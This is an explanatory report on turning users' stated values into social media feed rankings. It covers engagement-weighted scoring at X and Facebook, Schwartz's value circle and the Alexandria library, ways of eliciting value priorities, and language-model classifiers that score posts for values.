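# Turning users' stated values into social media feed rankings

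## How a feed is ranked, and what a user's values would have to change

A social media feed is a list of posts that a platform selects and orders for each user. On the largest platforms, the order comes mainly from predictions of engagement, meaning observable actions such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. None of those predictions measures what a user wants when they ask for a feed that is "more caring, less status-seeking". To act on that request, a system would have to turn it into numbers that the ranker can use to sort posts. Researchers have built and tested many of the steps, but nobody has yet shown a method that turns a user's request into a working commercial feed without losing part of what the user meant.

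### The stages of a feed ranker

A large platform has too many posts to examine each one closely for every user, so its system works in stages. Jonathan Stray, who works on an open feed for the social network Bluesky, describes these stages in *MySky* (2026), from AT Protocol, the open technical standard underneath Bluesky. The system first narrows millions of posts to a few thousand candidates that might suit the user, then gives each candidate a score. Finally, it reorders the scored posts so that one author or topic does not fill the feed, a step called re-ranking. Meta's *Ranking and Content* describes a similar start for Facebook, where the system gathers recent posts from the user's friends, Pages and Groups, then uses thousands of signals to predict which ones the user will find most interesting.

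More detail is available for X, formerly Twitter, because the company publishes parts of its code. X draws candidate posts from accounts the user follows and from a model that searches everyone else's posts. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an outside reader's walk through the code as of August 2026, X starts with a few thousand candidates, keeps 50 after scoring and shows 35. X also makes several adjustments after scoring. An author's second post in the same batch keeps 62.5% of its score, the third keeps 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75% of their score.

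All of these stages, including the first, matter to someone who wants a different kind of feed. If the system retrieves candidates by past behaviour and the user has spent years clicking on boasts, it may retrieve few caring posts, and later reordering can't add the ones it missed. The author adjustment can also work against the user's wish. If most of the caring posts come from one local charity, the adjustment cuts the score of its fourth post to about a third of what it was.

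### The weighted sum

The score is usually a weighted sum. A model trained on what users did in the past estimates how likely this user is to take each of several actions on this post. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, a number that sets how much the action counts, and adds up the results:

score = Σ w_k · P(action k)

Here k runs over the actions, w_k is the weight of action k, and P(action k) is its predicted probability. The sum is the ranking objective, which the ordering is meant to maximize. X's model predicts about sixty such probabilities per post.

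Social Media Today reported X's August 2026 weights, citing an analysis by Truman Dickerson of Business Insider. Copying a post's link counted about 20. A reply, a quote or a share by private message counted about 5, a follow 4, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. A block counted −31, a tap on "not interested" −43, a mute −59 and a report −234.

Two invented posts show the arithmetic. In one, a friend thanks the neighbours who brought meals during an illness. In the other, a stranger lists a salary and mocks people who earn less. The user would probably like the first and might well reply angrily to the second.

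| Action | Weight | Friend's thanks: probability | Adds | Stranger's boast: probability | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.06 | 0.300 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.080 |
| Not interested | −43 | 0.001 | −0.043 | 0.003 | −0.129 |
| Total | | | 0.077 | | 0.271 |

The stranger's boast scores much higher than the friend's post, mostly because of the predicted reply. X's other rules could still reverse the result. The boast drops to 0.203 after the 75% adjustment. X can also raise the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts between people who follow each other, which would lift the friend's post to 0.227 and put it first. The higher weight doesn't depend on caring. X has chosen to favour conversation between mutual followers, so a friend's boast would get the same weight.

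The weights only partly reflect what the platform thinks is important. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that they also allow for how often people take each action. Reports are so rare that their predicted probability needs a large multiplier to affect the score. The widely repeated claim that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5) is wrong, because the formula multiplies one viewer's predicted probabilities and does not count the likes or reports a post has already received.

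Twitter first published its weights in March 2023, which no major platform had done before, according to Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* In that first version a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, according to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*. When X released new code in early 2026, it appeared to leave the weights out, as the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* noted. The August release included them, and X has kept changing them since. Peter Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's reading of the code from about the start of December 2026, put a like at 0.708 and "not interested" at −55.72, compared with −43.2 in August. Only the ratios between weights matter for the sum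 itself. The "not interested" penalty became slightly lighter relative to a like, going from about 86 likes to about 79, but heavier relative to a copied link, whose weight stayed at 20.

Publishing a ranking formula only partly shows what a feed will do. Narayanan noted that Twitter could not release its trained models or the data behind them without violating users' privacy, so outsiders know the weights but not the probabilities. A post's reach also isn't proportional to its score. Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but Narayanan warned that their reach might have less than doubled or more than quadrupled, depending on the user and the post. Similarly, doubling the weight on caring would not necessarily double the number of caring posts a user sees.

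Engagement weights already reflect judgements about what is good. Bernstein, Christin and colleagues argued in *Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms* (2023) that feed algorithms favour the individual's agency, enjoyment and stimulation, whether or not anyone chose those values openly. Facebook's history shows how awkward it can be to choose the weights. Its "Meaningful Social Interactions" score, a weighted mix of likes, reactions, reshares and comments, was meant to encourage conversation between friends, but it ended up spreading more misinformation. Facebook also gave every emoji reaction five times the weight of a like, then cut the angry reaction's weight in steps to zero after evidence that it was promoting toxic and low-quality posts.

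For a user's values to affect the ranking, the sum would need new terms. Each post would need a value score for how strongly it expresses a value such as caring, and the user would need a weight for that value. These terms could replace the engagement terms or be added to them.

### Values, interests and passing wishes

A value here means a broad principle, such as caring, that a person treats as important across situations. Someone who values honesty values it with friends, colleagues and strangers, whereas norms and attitudes tend to belong to particular contexts. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) take this definition from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz and use his theory of basic values to rank feeds. An interest is a topic or kind of content that a person wants to see, such as cooking. A passing wish, such as wanting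 no election news tonight, applies to the moment.

Posts about the same interest can express very different values. One cooking video shows volunteers making soup for a shelter, another shows a grandmother's recipe passed down for generations, and a third shows a chef showing off an award. A filter for cooking would pass all three. A user who asked for more caring and less status-seeking would prefer the first to the third, and might want to see the first even without an interest in cooking.

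A system that mixes up the three kinds of wish makes predictable mistakes. If it treats "no election news tonight" as a value, it may hide politics for months. If it treats caring as an interest, it may fill the feed with articles about kindness when the user wanted to see people being kind.

### What people say and what they do

Engagement ranking relies on people's revealed preferences, which are inferred from their behaviour. Stated preferences are what people say they want. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Taxonomy of User Signals* (2025) treats the difference as a matter of degree, ranging from how long someone lingers on a post to the controls they set and the surveys they answer. The taxonomy also places signals on a scale from ambiguous to clear. Comments are ambiguous because people comment on posts they dislike as well as posts they like.

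That ambiguity matters a lot when replies are weighted heavily. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users about their values. They then compared each user's "Following" feed, which shows posts from accounts the user chose, with the "For You" feed, which X's algorithm selects. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts into "For You" if they conflicted with the user's values than if they matched them. Any feed that adds strangers' posts to a hand-picked list can be expected to drift somewhat. But the researchers also found that users were more likely to engage with content they disagreed with, and an engagement score rewards that behaviour.

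People seem to be aware of the difference. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults readily distinguished news that draws engagement from news that an ideal feed should put first. They also considered the feed as a whole, including its balance and range of perspectives. A "not interested" button cannot collect such judgements because each tap concerns a single post. These findings don't prove that stated preferences are always truer, since people can describe an ideal feed they would never open.

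### The chain of translations

Jonathan Stray and co-authors stated the problem early and broadly in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), asking how systems that select and personalise content could serve the values of the individuals and societies that use them. In 2023, Bernstein and colleagues proposed a practical method that involved taking a concept social scientists already know how to measure, turning it into an automated model, checking the model against human judgements, and adding it to the ranking algorithm. They focused more on societal values, such as respect for democracy, than on one user's settings, but their main warning applies to both. Any measure of a value differs from the value itself, and a system that maximises the measure can exploit the difference.

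With a single user's request there are several such gaps, one after another:

1. From words to priorities: "more caring" has to become a statement of how much caring matters to this person relative to other values, and someone who meant "more news of my friends' lives" may end up on record as wanting charity appeals.
2. From priorities to weights: knowing that a user puts caring above status does not settle whether it should count twice as much or twenty times as much.
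3. From posts to value scores: a model that reads a company's boast about its donations may score it as caring, and miss the care in a joke between old friends.
4. From scores to an order: once the system adds everything into one total, a high score on one value can hide a low score on another.
5. From that order to a feed that also serves a business: the platform fits in advertising and watches its usage figures, and either can override what the user asked for.

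X's default method for placing advertisements can move ordinary posts after the ranking is finished, so that each advertisement sits beside suitable material. Platforms also test changes to their algorithms against measures such as how many people open the app each day. Bernstein and colleagues recall that Facebook dropped an effort to demote posts users had rated "bad for the world" because people then used Facebook less.

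Jahanbakhsh and colleagues have built the first four links for users' own X feeds, using a language model to score the posts. They did this in controlled experiments, where the rankings did not have to serve advertisers.

A user who asked for less status-seeking and still sees a boast at the top of the feed is unlikely to know why. The weight may have been too small, the model may have scored the post incorrectly, or the system may have retrieved nothing better. MySky has a panel called "Why Am I Seeing This?" that shows where each post came from and how much each part of the ranking contributed to its position. This helps with faults in retrieval and scoring, but it would not show that the system had misinterpreted the user's request.

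## How users state their value priorities

To have a feed ranked by their values, users need a list to choose from and a way to say how much each value matters. The list limits what they can ask for. Two research teams have tried lists on people's own X feeds, one with 19 values and the other with 78. Neither list includes "status-seeking", so a user concerned with it would have to work out which entries come closest.

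### Schwartz's circle

The shorter list is Shalom Schwartz's. Researchers have tested and refined the questionnaire behind it since the 1980s, using answers from 49 countries, according to *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025). Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used the latest version in their re-ranking experiments and gave many of the values plainer names.

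| Group | Value | Name on the slider | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-directed thought | Independent thoughts | Forming one's own ideas |
| | Self-directed action | Independent actions | Deciding for oneself what to do |
| | Stimulation | Novelty | Excitement and change |
| | Hedonism | Pleasure | Enjoyment |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Achievement | Success by society's standards |
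| | Dominance | Power | Influence and command over others |
| | Resources | Wealth | Control of money and other resources |
| | Face | Reputation | Protecting one's public image |
| Conservation | Personal security | Personal security | Safety close to home |
| | Societal security | Societal security | A safe and stable society |
| | Tradition | Tradition | Keeping up family, cultural or religious customs |
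| | Rule conformity | Lawfulness | Obeying rules and laws |
| | Interpersonal conformity | Respect | Not upsetting other people |
| | Humility | Humility | Being humble |
| Self-transcendence | Caring | Caring | Devotion to the people one cares about |
| | Dependability | Responsibility | Being loyal and reliable |
| | Universal concern | Equality | Justice and protection for everyone |
| | Preservation of nature | Connection to nature | Protecting the environment |
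| | Tolerance | Tolerance | Accepting people unlike oneself |

Schwartz places the values in a circle. The table lists them in roughly that order, and the values in the last row are next to those in the first. Neighbouring values share a motive, so acting on one often serves the other. Achievement and dominance both serve a wish to stand above other people, while face and personal security both protect a person from threats. Values on opposite sides conflict because acting on one tends to get in the way of the other. For example, a manager who takes the credit for a team's work gains standing at the expense of the people she is supposed to look after. Hedonism, face and humility sit between groups and each belong to two.

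Caring and status-seeking sit almost opposite each other on this circle, so "more caring, less status-seeking" is a coherent request in Schwartz's terms. The user would raise caring and lower achievement, dominance, face and perhaps resources. A request for more tradition and more independent thought would combine conflicting values. Even a coherent request leaves choices open. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues imagine a user named Jeanne who wants less self-enhancement in general but still likes to hear about colleagues' successes, so she lowers most of the values in that group and raises achievement.

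Users can also misread the plainer names. Someone who wants to reduce status-seeking could easily overlook the self-enhancement group because its user-facing title is "Personal Growth". "Respect" means not upsetting people, but a user might read it as admiration.

### Alexandria's library of 78 values

In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2026) built the longer list by combining six existing ones. Three came from general research on people and cultures: Milton Rokeach's value survey, Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs and Geert Hofstede's dimensions of national culture. The other three concerned online systems: Stray and co-authors' list of values for recommender systems, a survey of what Reddit members value in their communities, and a study of exchanges on the Chinese network Weibo.

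The team shortened the combined list in two stages. The appendix to the preprint (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives the counts. The starting counts add up to 146, although the main text gives the total as 145.

| Source | At the start | After filtering | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rokeach | 36 | 32 | 22 |
| Hofstede | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| Maslow | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Recommender systems | 31 | 24 | 10 |
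| Reddit | 29 | 9 | 6 |
| Weibo | 28 | 24 | 23 |
| Total | 146 | 111 | 78 |

Filtering removed every item that a language model could not judge from a single post, such as "Control over your recommender", which describes a platform, and "Diversity of content", which describes a whole feed. The team also dropped items such as "Personal preferences" that depend too much on the individual reader. This makes sense for scoring posts, but users cannot ask for a more varied feed as a result.

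The team then shortened the definitions and merged values that tended to appear together. They collected about 480 posts from each of 100 X users' feeds, had a language model label the posts for all 111 values, and calculated how strongly each pair of values was correlated across a sample of posts. Where the correlation reached 0.6, they kept the first value of the pair and dropped the other. They dropped "Happiness", for example, because it was closely correlated with "Cheerful". But two values can appear in the same posts without meaning the same thing, and a person who values lasting happiness may not want a feed full of jokes. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that their method can merge values that some people would keep separate, but they accept this in exchange for a shorter list.

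The resulting library mixes broad principles, such as "Freedom", "Wisdom" and "True friendship", with entries that are closer to kinds of content, such as "Adding humor" and "Spam, Reposts, Bots". One odd-looking entry, "Asking for a better deal", is there because the Weibo list came from replies to tourism marketers.

Alexandria is a browser extension for X. It first shows the user five values: "A world at peace", "Education and Entertainment", "Knowledge, informativeness", "Appreciation" and "Collectivism". The team chose these by sorting the value definitions into five clusters of similar meaning and taking the most central value from each. The user can raise, lower or ignore each one. The extension then suggests ten more values that resemble the user's choices. Another page lists the whole library, with sliders that set how strongly to raise or lower each value, from 0.1 to 1. The extension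 gathers about 70 posts from the user's "For You" feed and reorders them in five to ten seconds.

Kolluri and colleagues illustrate the process with an invented user, Tina, who finds the boasting on her feed overwhelming. She lowers "Achievement" and "Inspiration, awe", and the boastful posts move down her feed. She then raises "Adding humor" and "Cheerful", but finds she also likes some dark humour, so she reduces "Cheerful" to 0.5. Tina works out what she wants partly by seeing what each change does.

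### What people did with the library

The team first interviewed 12 X users as they tried the extension. Each started with one of the six source lists, without knowing that a larger library existed, and then used the full library. Ten of the 12 preferred the full library. Some found values in it that were more concrete or closer to how they would word them. Since everyone used the full library second, some of the preference may have come from practice.

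Many interviewees had no particular values in mind beforehand and worked out what they wanted as they went along. One saw "obedient" on the list, thought of "trad wife" videos and decided against it. Another got a lot of political posts after the first re-ranking, asked herself which of her choices had caused this, and went back to change them.

In the larger study, Kolluri and colleagues randomly assigned 257 American X users to the full library (44 people) or to one of the six source lists (32 to 42 people each). Participants adjusted their values and browsed the re-ranked feed for ten minutes, then wrote down any values they found missing.

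People with the full library adjusted about 38 values on average, or half of it, though the number varied widely. Most raised "Knowledge, informativeness", and more than half raised "Usefulness" and "Wisdom". Among the values popular with both groups, "Cheerful" had the highest average weight, at 0.47 on a scale from −1 to 1. "Spam, Reposts, Bots" averaged −0.33. At least 32% of users adjusted even the least popular value, "Committing", which covers promises to act on a post. The team concludes that people need a large library to express their different preferences. That may be true, but the number of adjustments is weak evidence for it, because people who change 38 settings in a short session are probably trying some of them out.

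The starting screen also mattered. All five values it showed were among the eight that people adjusted most, including "Collectivism", which few users would likely think of unprompted. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of opening values may influence what people explore.

They also found that 17 values had weaker average weights in the full library than in the shorter lists. "Equality" fell from 0.50 to 0.07, and the team suggests that people had replaced it with more precise choices, such as "Care, compassion, empathy" or "Tolerance". The detailed figures also suggest that some averages were near zero more because users disagreed about the value than because they ignored it. Among full-library users, 36% raised "Equality" and 30% lowered it. "A world at peace" fell from 0.62 to −0.02, with 39% raising it and 41% lowering it.

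People with the shorter lists gave 84 answers that named a missing value, and the team found a match in the full library for 55 of them. The two researchers who judged the matches agreed only moderately, so they counted a match only when both saw one. The library had no match for "great wealth accumulation", which one person wanted, or for queerness or allyship.

### Conflicts or coverage

Schwartz's list is a quarter of the length of Alexandria's, but it has a place for the wish about wealth, under "Resources". His theory tries to cover the main ways in which people's motives differ, so that narrower values fall somewhere on the circle. Alexandria covers the values its six sources included. It is stronger on everyday wishes about content, with entries for humour, accuracy and useful information that Schwartz's list lacks.

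Jahanbakhsh and colleagues criticise Alexandria for leaving out the relationships between values, since any ranking has to favour some values at the expense of others. The library even omits oppositions found in its sources. Hofstede contrasts individualism with collectivism and short-term with long-term orientation, but Alexandria lists all four as separate items, so a user can set both sides of a pair to the maximum without any warning. If the conflicts within a list were known, an interface could point them out and let the user choose which value takes priority.

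So far no one has built that interface for feeds. The sliders Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested move independently, and they acknowledge that this hid some of the conflicts between values from users. The circle describes tensions within a person's life, which need not appear in every post. A nurse's story of finally passing an exam to help more patients expresses both achievement and caring, so a system that treated the two as strict opposites would misjudge it.

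No study has directly compared the lists. Schwartz's was not one of the six in the Alexandria experiment, so the results show only how a large library compares with other short lists. A designer could combine the approaches by using Schwartz's values for the main settings and offering content wishes, such as humour, separately.

### The questionnaire

Psychologists usually measure Schwartz's values without asking people to rate the values directly. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) collects four instruments for measuring them. The instrument for the 19 values, the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire, contains 57 short descriptions of a person, three for each value. One description, quoted in *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, is "It is important to her to care for nature". Respondents mark how similar they are to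 the person, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me").

The score for a value is the average of its three answers minus the person's average over all 57:

centred score = mean of the value's 3 items − mean of all 57 items

*AI and My Values* (2026) spells out a calculation that corrects for some people giving high marks to everything. It subtracts each person's average across all answers from their average for each value. Suppose Ana's answers on caring average 5.3 and all her answers average 5.0, while Ben's averages are 4.3 and 3.0. Ana's centred score for caring is 0.3 and Ben's is 1.3. Ana gave caring higher marks than Ben did, but Ben rated it further above his own average.

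The correction can give a negative score to a value the person endorses. Since every value has three items, a person's 19 centred scores always add up to zero, and anyone with a score above zero must have another below it. If Ana's answers on tradition average 4.5, her centred score is −0.5. She has said that people who keep up traditions are a good deal like her, but a ranker that used the score directly as a weight would push posts about tradition down. *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* notes that some researchers criticise centring, and it also reports tests repeated with the raw scores. The scoring manual, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data (instructions for the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire)* (2016), specifies which analyses should use centred scores and which should not. Setting feed weights is a new use, and a designer would have to decide how the ranker should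 treat a negative score.

In their first experiment, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues avoided the problem by taking each person's highest-scoring values that appeared in the available posts, then giving one value at a time a weight of 1 and the rest zero. This kept the order of the top values but discarded how far apart their scores were. Participants could usually pick out the resulting feed without a label, but a single value is far from a full statement of someone's priorities.

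Respondents can fill in the questionnaire without knowing what "universal concern" means or how a ranker works, but its 57 items take patience. Some of the scores are also less reliable than others. In *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, a standard measure of how well a value's items agree with one another, on which 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.59 for humility to 0.87 for nature. A platform could use a shorter form, such as the 10-item or 20-item one in *Two Short Measures of Values (TIVI and TwIVI)*, but these cover an older set of ten values, with a single "security" value instead of separate personal and societal ones.

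People's value profiles may also differ less than expected. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) collected questionnaire profiles from 959 Americans and found that many were similar, so it selected 152 that differed as much as possible. A feed based only on a questionnaire might give many users similar weights.

### Sliders

With a slider, users set the weight directly. In the second experiment by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, participants could set each value between −1 and 1 in steps of 0.25, and the feed beside the sliders reordered as they did. They chose positive numbers to see more of a value, negative numbers to see less, and zero to leave it out of the ranking. A zero on the questionnaire instead means that a value is about as important to a person as their values are on average.

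Users have more to understand with sliders. They have to grasp each value from its name and a short definition, and some definitions helped little. "Pleasure", for example, was defined as "Hedonism". Users also have to judge how strongly to weight each value. If they set tradition to 1 and personal security to 0.25, a post about personal security needs four times the score of a post about tradition to rank equally. They also have to guess which posts a change will move up. In a separate study, 13 people thought aloud while using the sliders, and one said it was unclear how some of the concepts would translate into a ranking. Watching the feed change helps users see the effect, provided their feed contains posts that express the value.

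In the second experiment, 250 participants were split into groups that could adjust one, two, three, four, five or all 19 sliders. Their ratings of how hard the task was did not differ significantly between the groups. In their comments, however, some participants with a limit complained that they had to leave out values they cared about, while some with all 19 sliders felt overwhelmed.

Sliders also cannot express conditions. For example, a user might want posts about societal security and caring only when the subject is politics. That preference is easier to state in a written request.

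### Choosing between values

A designer could instead ask users to choose. In a paired comparison, the user sees two values and picks the more important one. Schwartz's 19 values make 171 pairs, too many to ask about, so a system would ask about some of them and estimate the rest. A common statistical model gives each value a strength u and assumes that

P(the user picks i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_i − u_j))

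If the strengths are equal, the user picks each value half the time. If caring is stronger than achievement by 1, the user picks caring about 73% of the time. The output is the set of strengths that best fits the user's answers.

Best-worst choices gather more information from each question. If the user sees four values and picks the most and least important, those two choices settle the order of five of the six possible pairs. A simple score for each value is the number of times the user picked it as best minus the number of times they picked it as worst.

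Both methods stop people from rating everything highly, a problem that centring tries to correct afterwards. The user has to understand the values well enough to weigh them against each other but doesn't have to score them. Choices reveal only the differences in strength between values, which is a problem for a feed. Adding 10 to every strength in the formula would leave all the predictions unchanged. A user who puts wealth last may want fewer posts about it or may just want the other 18 values more, and the system would need another question to find out which.

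Neither Alexandria nor the Schwartz experiments used these methods. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues mention an alternative called metric elicitation, in which an algorithm estimates a person's weights from their choices between results. A feed user could compare two orderings of the same posts without learning the names of any values. But the user might prefer one ordering because of a single funny post, so estimating their weights well would take many comparisons.

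### Interviews about past choices

All these methods start from a list that someone else wrote. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, argue that words such as "freedom" or "authenticity" give a system too little guidance on what to do. Drawing on the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define a value as a set of things that a person pays attention to when choosing and that matter to that person beyond getting the choice made. Someone picking a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk, but only the second concern reflects what the person cherishes.

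The team built a chatbot that draws out these concerns. When a participant offers a slogan or a rule, the chatbot can ask what good thing the rule protects. It can also ask about a time the participant lived by the value, or about someone they admire and what that person would pay attention to. It then checks that the things described matter in themselves and writes them up as a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. The participant can edit the card until it seems right.

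In one trial, 500 Americans discussed how a chatbot should answer questions about abortion, parenting and the weapons used in the US Capitol riot of January 6, 2021. Of these, 97% arrived at a values card, including people who began with slogans such as "Abortion is murder". The process took a median of 15 minutes, including votes on other people's cards, and 89.1% felt that it represented them well. Nobody has shown that cards made this way would describe what people want in a feed.

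Values cards are attractive for a feed because they are detailed. Klingefjord and colleagues show that "honesty" can yield separate cards about matching claims to the evidence, avoiding misunderstandings and speaking authentically. "Caring" could split in a similar way. One user might look for moments when friends admit that they need help, and another for strangers organising relief after a flood, but Schwartz's slider gives both users the same number.

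The interview produces text and no numbers, so a language model would have to judge posts against the card, and a user with several cards would still need some way to weight them against each other. Users need no special vocabulary, but they must be able to recall real choices and notice when the chatbot credits them with views they didn't express. After 15 minutes with a friendly interviewer, they may accept a well-written card too readily.

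Klingefjord and colleagues also compared cards in pairs, but for a different purpose. A language model wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person had become wiser. The team then ranked the cards with PageRank, a method originally used for web pages, in which a card ranks higher if it beats other highly ranked cards. The ranking shows which values a group considers wiser in a given situation, but a user who wants a kinder feed has not asked for the group's view.

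Language models can also infer users' values from conversations about other topics. In *AI and My Values*, the model inferred stimulation and tradition from a chat about a rodeo, and achievement and self-direction from one about guilt over a PhD. This requires almost no effort from the user, but the user would have to confirm the inferred values before they counted as a stated preference.

### Do people want to see what they value?

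Ranking a feed with a life-values questionnaire assumes that people want to read about what matters to them. In Schwartz's theory, people carry their values from one situation to another, which gives this assumption some support. Klingefjord and colleagues, however, argue that values depend heavily on context.

In the second experiment by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 47 participants completed the questionnaire and then could freely adjust all 19 sliders. For each person, the team calculated the correlation between the 19 questionnaire scores and the slider settings, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The average correlation was 0.39, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and it was positive for 44 of the 47 participants (93.6%).

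People's life values are loosely related to the values they choose for their feeds. A correlation of 0.39 means that the questionnaire scores account for only about 15% of the variation in the slider settings. Only 38.3% of participants had a correlation that was statistically significant on its own, but this is weak evidence against a relationship, because with only 19 values a correlation has to reach about 0.46 to pass the usual test. Participants had just answered 57 questions about their values, which may have encouraged them to set the sliders to match, but unreliable scores and coarse slider steps would make any real relationship look weaker.

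Participants' settings also tended to be consistent with the conflicts Schwartz describes between values, although the interface didn't enforce them. Participants were more likely to move neighbouring values (such as caring and universal concern) in the same direction than to raise opposing values (such as tradition and self-directed thought) together. The tendency was weak but statistically significant. It suggests that an interface could use Schwartz's circle to spot settings a user might want to reconsider, though it would be wrong to correct them automatically.

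Security is an example of why the match is so loose. One of the questionnaire's statements describes a person for whom it is important that their country "is secure and stable". Someone who marks this as "very much like me" wants to live in a safe country. On a feed, the posts that express societal security may well be about crime, border controls or preparations for war. One person who gives that answer might want those posts as a warning, while another might find that they destroy any feeling of safety. Something similar may explain why 41% of Alexandria's full-library users turned down "A world at peace", since posts about peace are often about war, but the study didn't collect their reasons.

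Participants who thought aloud gave their own reasons for their settings. One valued nature but turned it down on X because "people are just going to amplify the worst part of it". She would have liked to see such posts if other users had been able to understand them. Others used the value settings to find posts on particular topics. One participant who wanted posts about AI raised "Achievement", which also brought up a motivational speaker he liked. He was using the setting to express an interest, and a system that treated it as a value would have shown him more boasts.

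Slider settings may also reflect what a person feels is missing from their feed. Hedonism and stimulation were the most strongly expressed values in the participants' original feeds. Someone who loves novelty might therefore leave the stimulation slider alone, or even lower it, because their feed already has plenty.

Questionnaire answers therefore work better as a starting point than as final settings. A system could use them to set the sliders, show the resulting feed and let the user correct it. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest a button for marking a post that "aligns with my values". They also recommend letting users revisit their settings, because values can shift when, for example, someone's social circumstances change. Users may also need different settings on different platforms. The participant who turned nature down on X used that platform for "unserious purposes" and wanted value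 controls on Instagram, where she saw posts about news and helping people.

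## How posts are scored for the values they express

To apply a user's caring slider, the ranker needs a score for how much caring each post expresses. Researchers now usually get that score from a large language model. They give the model a definition of the value, sometimes with a few scored examples, and have it rate each post on a fixed scale. A program that assigns labels or scores to posts like this is called a classifier.

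### From a definition to a prompt

Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) developed this method for feeds in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*. To reduce hostility between supporters of the two main American parties, they started from a measure of "anti-democratic attitudes" that political scientists had used in a study of about 32,000 people. The measure covers eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party's supporters, support for partisan violence and distrust of people in general.

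The original measure was for people, so the team adapted it to posts. Two researchers wrote a codebook, a set of rules for rating a post from 1 to 3 on each of eight attitudes. For partisan animosity, they looked for name-calling and for emotion or exaggeration. A post with neither got a 1, a post with one got a 2, and a post with both got a 3. The eight ratings add up to between 8 and 24. The researchers rated 405 political posts from Facebook and agreed closely, scoring 0.895 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

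The team then turned the codebook into eight prompts for GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Each prompt contained an attitude's name, its definition, the rating rules and an instruction to give a rating with a reason. The team refined the prompts on 205 of the posts and tested them on the other 200. GPT-4's totals put the test posts in much the same order as the researchers' totals, with a rank correlation of 0.75.

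The totals hid some weak results. On support for undemocratic practices, GPT-4 and the researchers agreed no better than chance. On support for undemocratic candidates, GPT-4 gave the same rating as the researchers to 97.5% of posts, but the researchers had rated 99% of posts as 1, so a program that always answered 1 would have agreed with them more often.

The rules can also fail to measure what a score is supposed to measure. When rating support for undemocratic practices, a post got a 3 if it supported such a practice and contained both name-calling and emotion. It got a 2 if it contained either name-calling or emotion but didn't support such a practice. The rules had no rating for a calm post arguing that a governor should ignore the courts. A codebook for caring could fail in the same way if its scores depended on warm language and it missed a dry post explaining how to get a neighbour's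 wheelchair ramp approved.

Jia and colleagues also tested the scores on readers. Their first experiment, with 1,380 Democrats and Republicans, used the researchers' own ratings. People whose feeds put high-scoring posts at the bottom were about 5 points less hostile to the other party, on a 101-point scale, than people whose feeds were ordered by engagement. In a second experiment with 558 people, GPT-4's ratings worked about as well as the researchers'. But a chronological feed did just as well as the re-ranked one in the first experiment, so the results support replacing human raters with a model more strongly than they support using this ranking. The participants also read only political posts. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a later experiment that used the same eight attitudes to re-rank people's own X feeds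 for a week.

### Nineteen values in one prompt

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues applied the method to Schwartz's 19 values, using a later OpenAI model, GPT-4o. Their prompt contains the 19 definitions, a scale from 0 (the post does not reflect the value) to 6 (the post strongly reflects the value), and two posts that the researchers had scored by hand. The model receives a post's text and images, along with the titles and descriptions of any links, and returns a score for each value. The team scored all the values together because Schwartz's theory treats them as related.

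In one published example, a post's writer says that managers fought to promote them to vice-president at Amazon and pay them more, and offers to teach the method. The model gave the post 6 for achievement, 3 for power and 2 for reputation. Those scores would help a user who wants less status-seeking in their feed. The model also gave it 2 for humility and 0 for wealth, which both look wrong.

The two hand-scored examples in the prompt can shift the meaning of a value. One is a post from a war zone about people shot while carrying white flags, which the researchers scored 6 for caring. The prompt defines caring as "Devotion to those they care about", but the people in the post appear to be strangers to its author. In Schwartz's terms, the post is closer to universal concern, for which it scored 5. A model that follows this example may count concern for anyone as caring. That is broader than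 the value the questionnaire measures, though many users would probably be happy with it. Both examples also score 0 on every value outside the self-transcendence group, so neither shows the model how to score a post that expresses those other values, such as a boast.

### How close the scores come to the average reader

To check the classifier, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used posts that Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values?*, had asked people to rate on the same scale. They chose 4,562 posts with at least four raters each (the appendix says 4,503) and treated the average rating as the consensus. The model's scores were 0.95 points away from the consensus on average. For comparison, the team took each rater in turn and measured the distance to the average of the others:

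individual error = average over raters i of | v_i − mean rating of the other raters |

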